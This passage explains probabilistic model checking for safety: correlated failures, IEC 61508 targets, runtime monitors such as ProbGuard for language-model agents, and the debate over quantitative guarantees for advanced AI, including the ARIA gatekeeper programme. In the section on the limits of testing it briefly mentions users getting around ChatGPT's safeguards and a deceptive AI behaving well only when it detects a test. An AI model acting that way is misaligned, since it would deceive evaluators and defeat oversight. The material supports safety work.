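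The figure of 63% depends on crashes being independent across missions. Suppose the whole fleet has a software fault with probability 0.001, that the fault makes each mission crash with probability 0.001, and that robots without it never crash. The average crash probability is still 10⁻⁶ per mission, so the expected number of crashes in a million missions is still one. The chance of any crash in those missions falls to 0.1%, but if the fault is present, about 1,000 crashes follow unless someone stops the fleet.

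Backups also help less when their failures share a cause. If two sensors each miss a person with probability 0.001 and fail independently, both miss with probability 10⁻⁶. If smoke that blinds both sensors causes a tenth of each sensor's misses, both miss with probability at least 10⁻⁴. A model checker computes the correct probability only if the modeller includes the smoke in the model's state.

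### Probability targets in safety standards

Many safety standards use safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four. For a safety function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 fewer than 10⁻⁸. If the robot's missions take half an hour, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per mission is a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That rate is low enough for level 1 but not for level 2, whose limit is 10⁻⁶.

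Model checking contributes to a safety case by computing a design's failure rate from the failure rates of its components. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an early example in which researchers checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and identified the precise causes of violations. Others have studied railway infrastructure and vehicle guidance by combining model checking with fault trees, which show the combinations of faults that lead to an accident. Researchers studying pacemakers added a probabilistic model of the heart and computed the probability that the device works correctly.

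The numerical targets in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures. For design and software faults, the standard prescribes development and testing methods, because these faults cause the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. A neural network that selects a dangerous action in some state has a fault of this kind. A model checker can compute how often runs reach that state, but the reliability of the processor is not evidence that the network selects safe actions.

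### Checking the model in operation

After deployment, a monitor can compare the model with new observations. Dalrymple and colleagues propose switching to a backup controller when the model appears inaccurate, since turning off a car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

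Counting accidents is too slow for this purpose. Suppose the crash probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per mission. Even a betting test designed for this change, with a 5% limit on false alarms, needs roughly 200,000 missions and two crashes to detect it. Tests can detect changes in common events much sooner. If the long route's probability of turning back rises from 0.48 to 0.58, a similar test needs about 150 attempts. A monitor should therefore track the model's frequent transitions as well as accidents, though it will still be slow to detect a change that affects only rare transitions.

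### Probabilistic checks on language-model agents

A monitor can also use a model to predict danger. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability falls below a threshold such as 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent.

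On household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. In a driving simulator, whose controller was not a language model, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms, but only 0.01 seconds ahead in one scenario.

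These results support using ProbGuard as an alarm but don't validate its probabilities. Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each driving model from 30 runs, which they say is well below what a PAC guarantee requires. For these models, the factor that bounds how much estimation errors can grow was 10⁷ to 10⁸, and the required number of samples increases with its square. The warnings also change the agent's behaviour, but the chain describes the agent without them.

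*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) addresses the independence problem. Suppose an agent is about to send out a text based on two messages, and a classifier gives the first a 0.45 probability of containing a secret and the second 0.25. A filter that blocks any message scored above 0.5 lets both through. The probability that at least one contains a secret is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59 if the two events are independent, and can be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

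The method computes an upper bound that holds for every possible dependence. The exact calculation grows exponentially, so the monitor solves a simpler problem whose answer may be too high but never too low. On agent benchmarks, this gave a better balance of security and usefulness than earlier methods. The bound assumes that attackers cannot influence the classifier's error rate, which is a strong assumption for an agent that reads text from strangers.

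There is little other work of this kind. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) included only one study on probabilistic safety, ProbGuard, and found none that used PCTL to check language-model agents' plans. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) models text generation as a Markov chain in PRISM. Such a chain can give the probability of a particular text, but computing the probability that the text causes harm requires a model of its readers.

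### Quantitative guarantees for advanced AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want advanced AI systems to have quantitative guarantees. Their proposal has three components: a world model that describes how the AI affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in the model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They suggest PCTL as one possible specification language.

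Their case starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system could also behave well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about 25% of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce that rate to below 0.4%. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, another proponent argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are.

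Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not the world, and that nobody can model the most serious threats. Predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the body's 36 trillion cells for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proposals that depend on such predictions would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

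A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was much narrower and covered things like DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list of pathogens needs no model of the body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes this example, but it also describes an AI that bounds the risk of harmful applications for any sequence, which would need the biological knowledge that is missing.

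Dickson also argues that if such proofs were practical, valuable examples would already exist. In a reply to the essay, a proponent accepts most of the specific criticisms but expects stronger adversaries and AI that is better at mathematics to change the situation. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, which reduces the work of verification but does not provide measurements of cells or people.

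Dalrymple and colleagues reject the objection that the world is too complex to model, arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty and leave human behaviour unspecified. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate models are possible. However, such a model might exist only inside the AI, where people cannot inspect it. Their best point is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

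Explicit assumptions still don't guarantee a useful bound. If a model lets people do anything, someone can jump in front of the delivery robot, and the maximum crash probability is 1. To get a lower number, the designers have to limit what people do in the model and then find evidence for those limits.

The British research agency ARIA has funded an attempt to put the proposal into practice, a £59 million programme to build a "gatekeeper" that would use a formal world model and safety specifications to check AI agents that manage physical systems (ARIA, 2025). In November 2025, the agency cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for this. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the required abilities would soon exist anyway.

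By May 2026, the programme had moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and Ammann, its new director, considered international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where verified software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, has already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software suits formal proof because the program itself can serve as most of the model. Ammann plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. These applications will also require validated models of physical processes and people.
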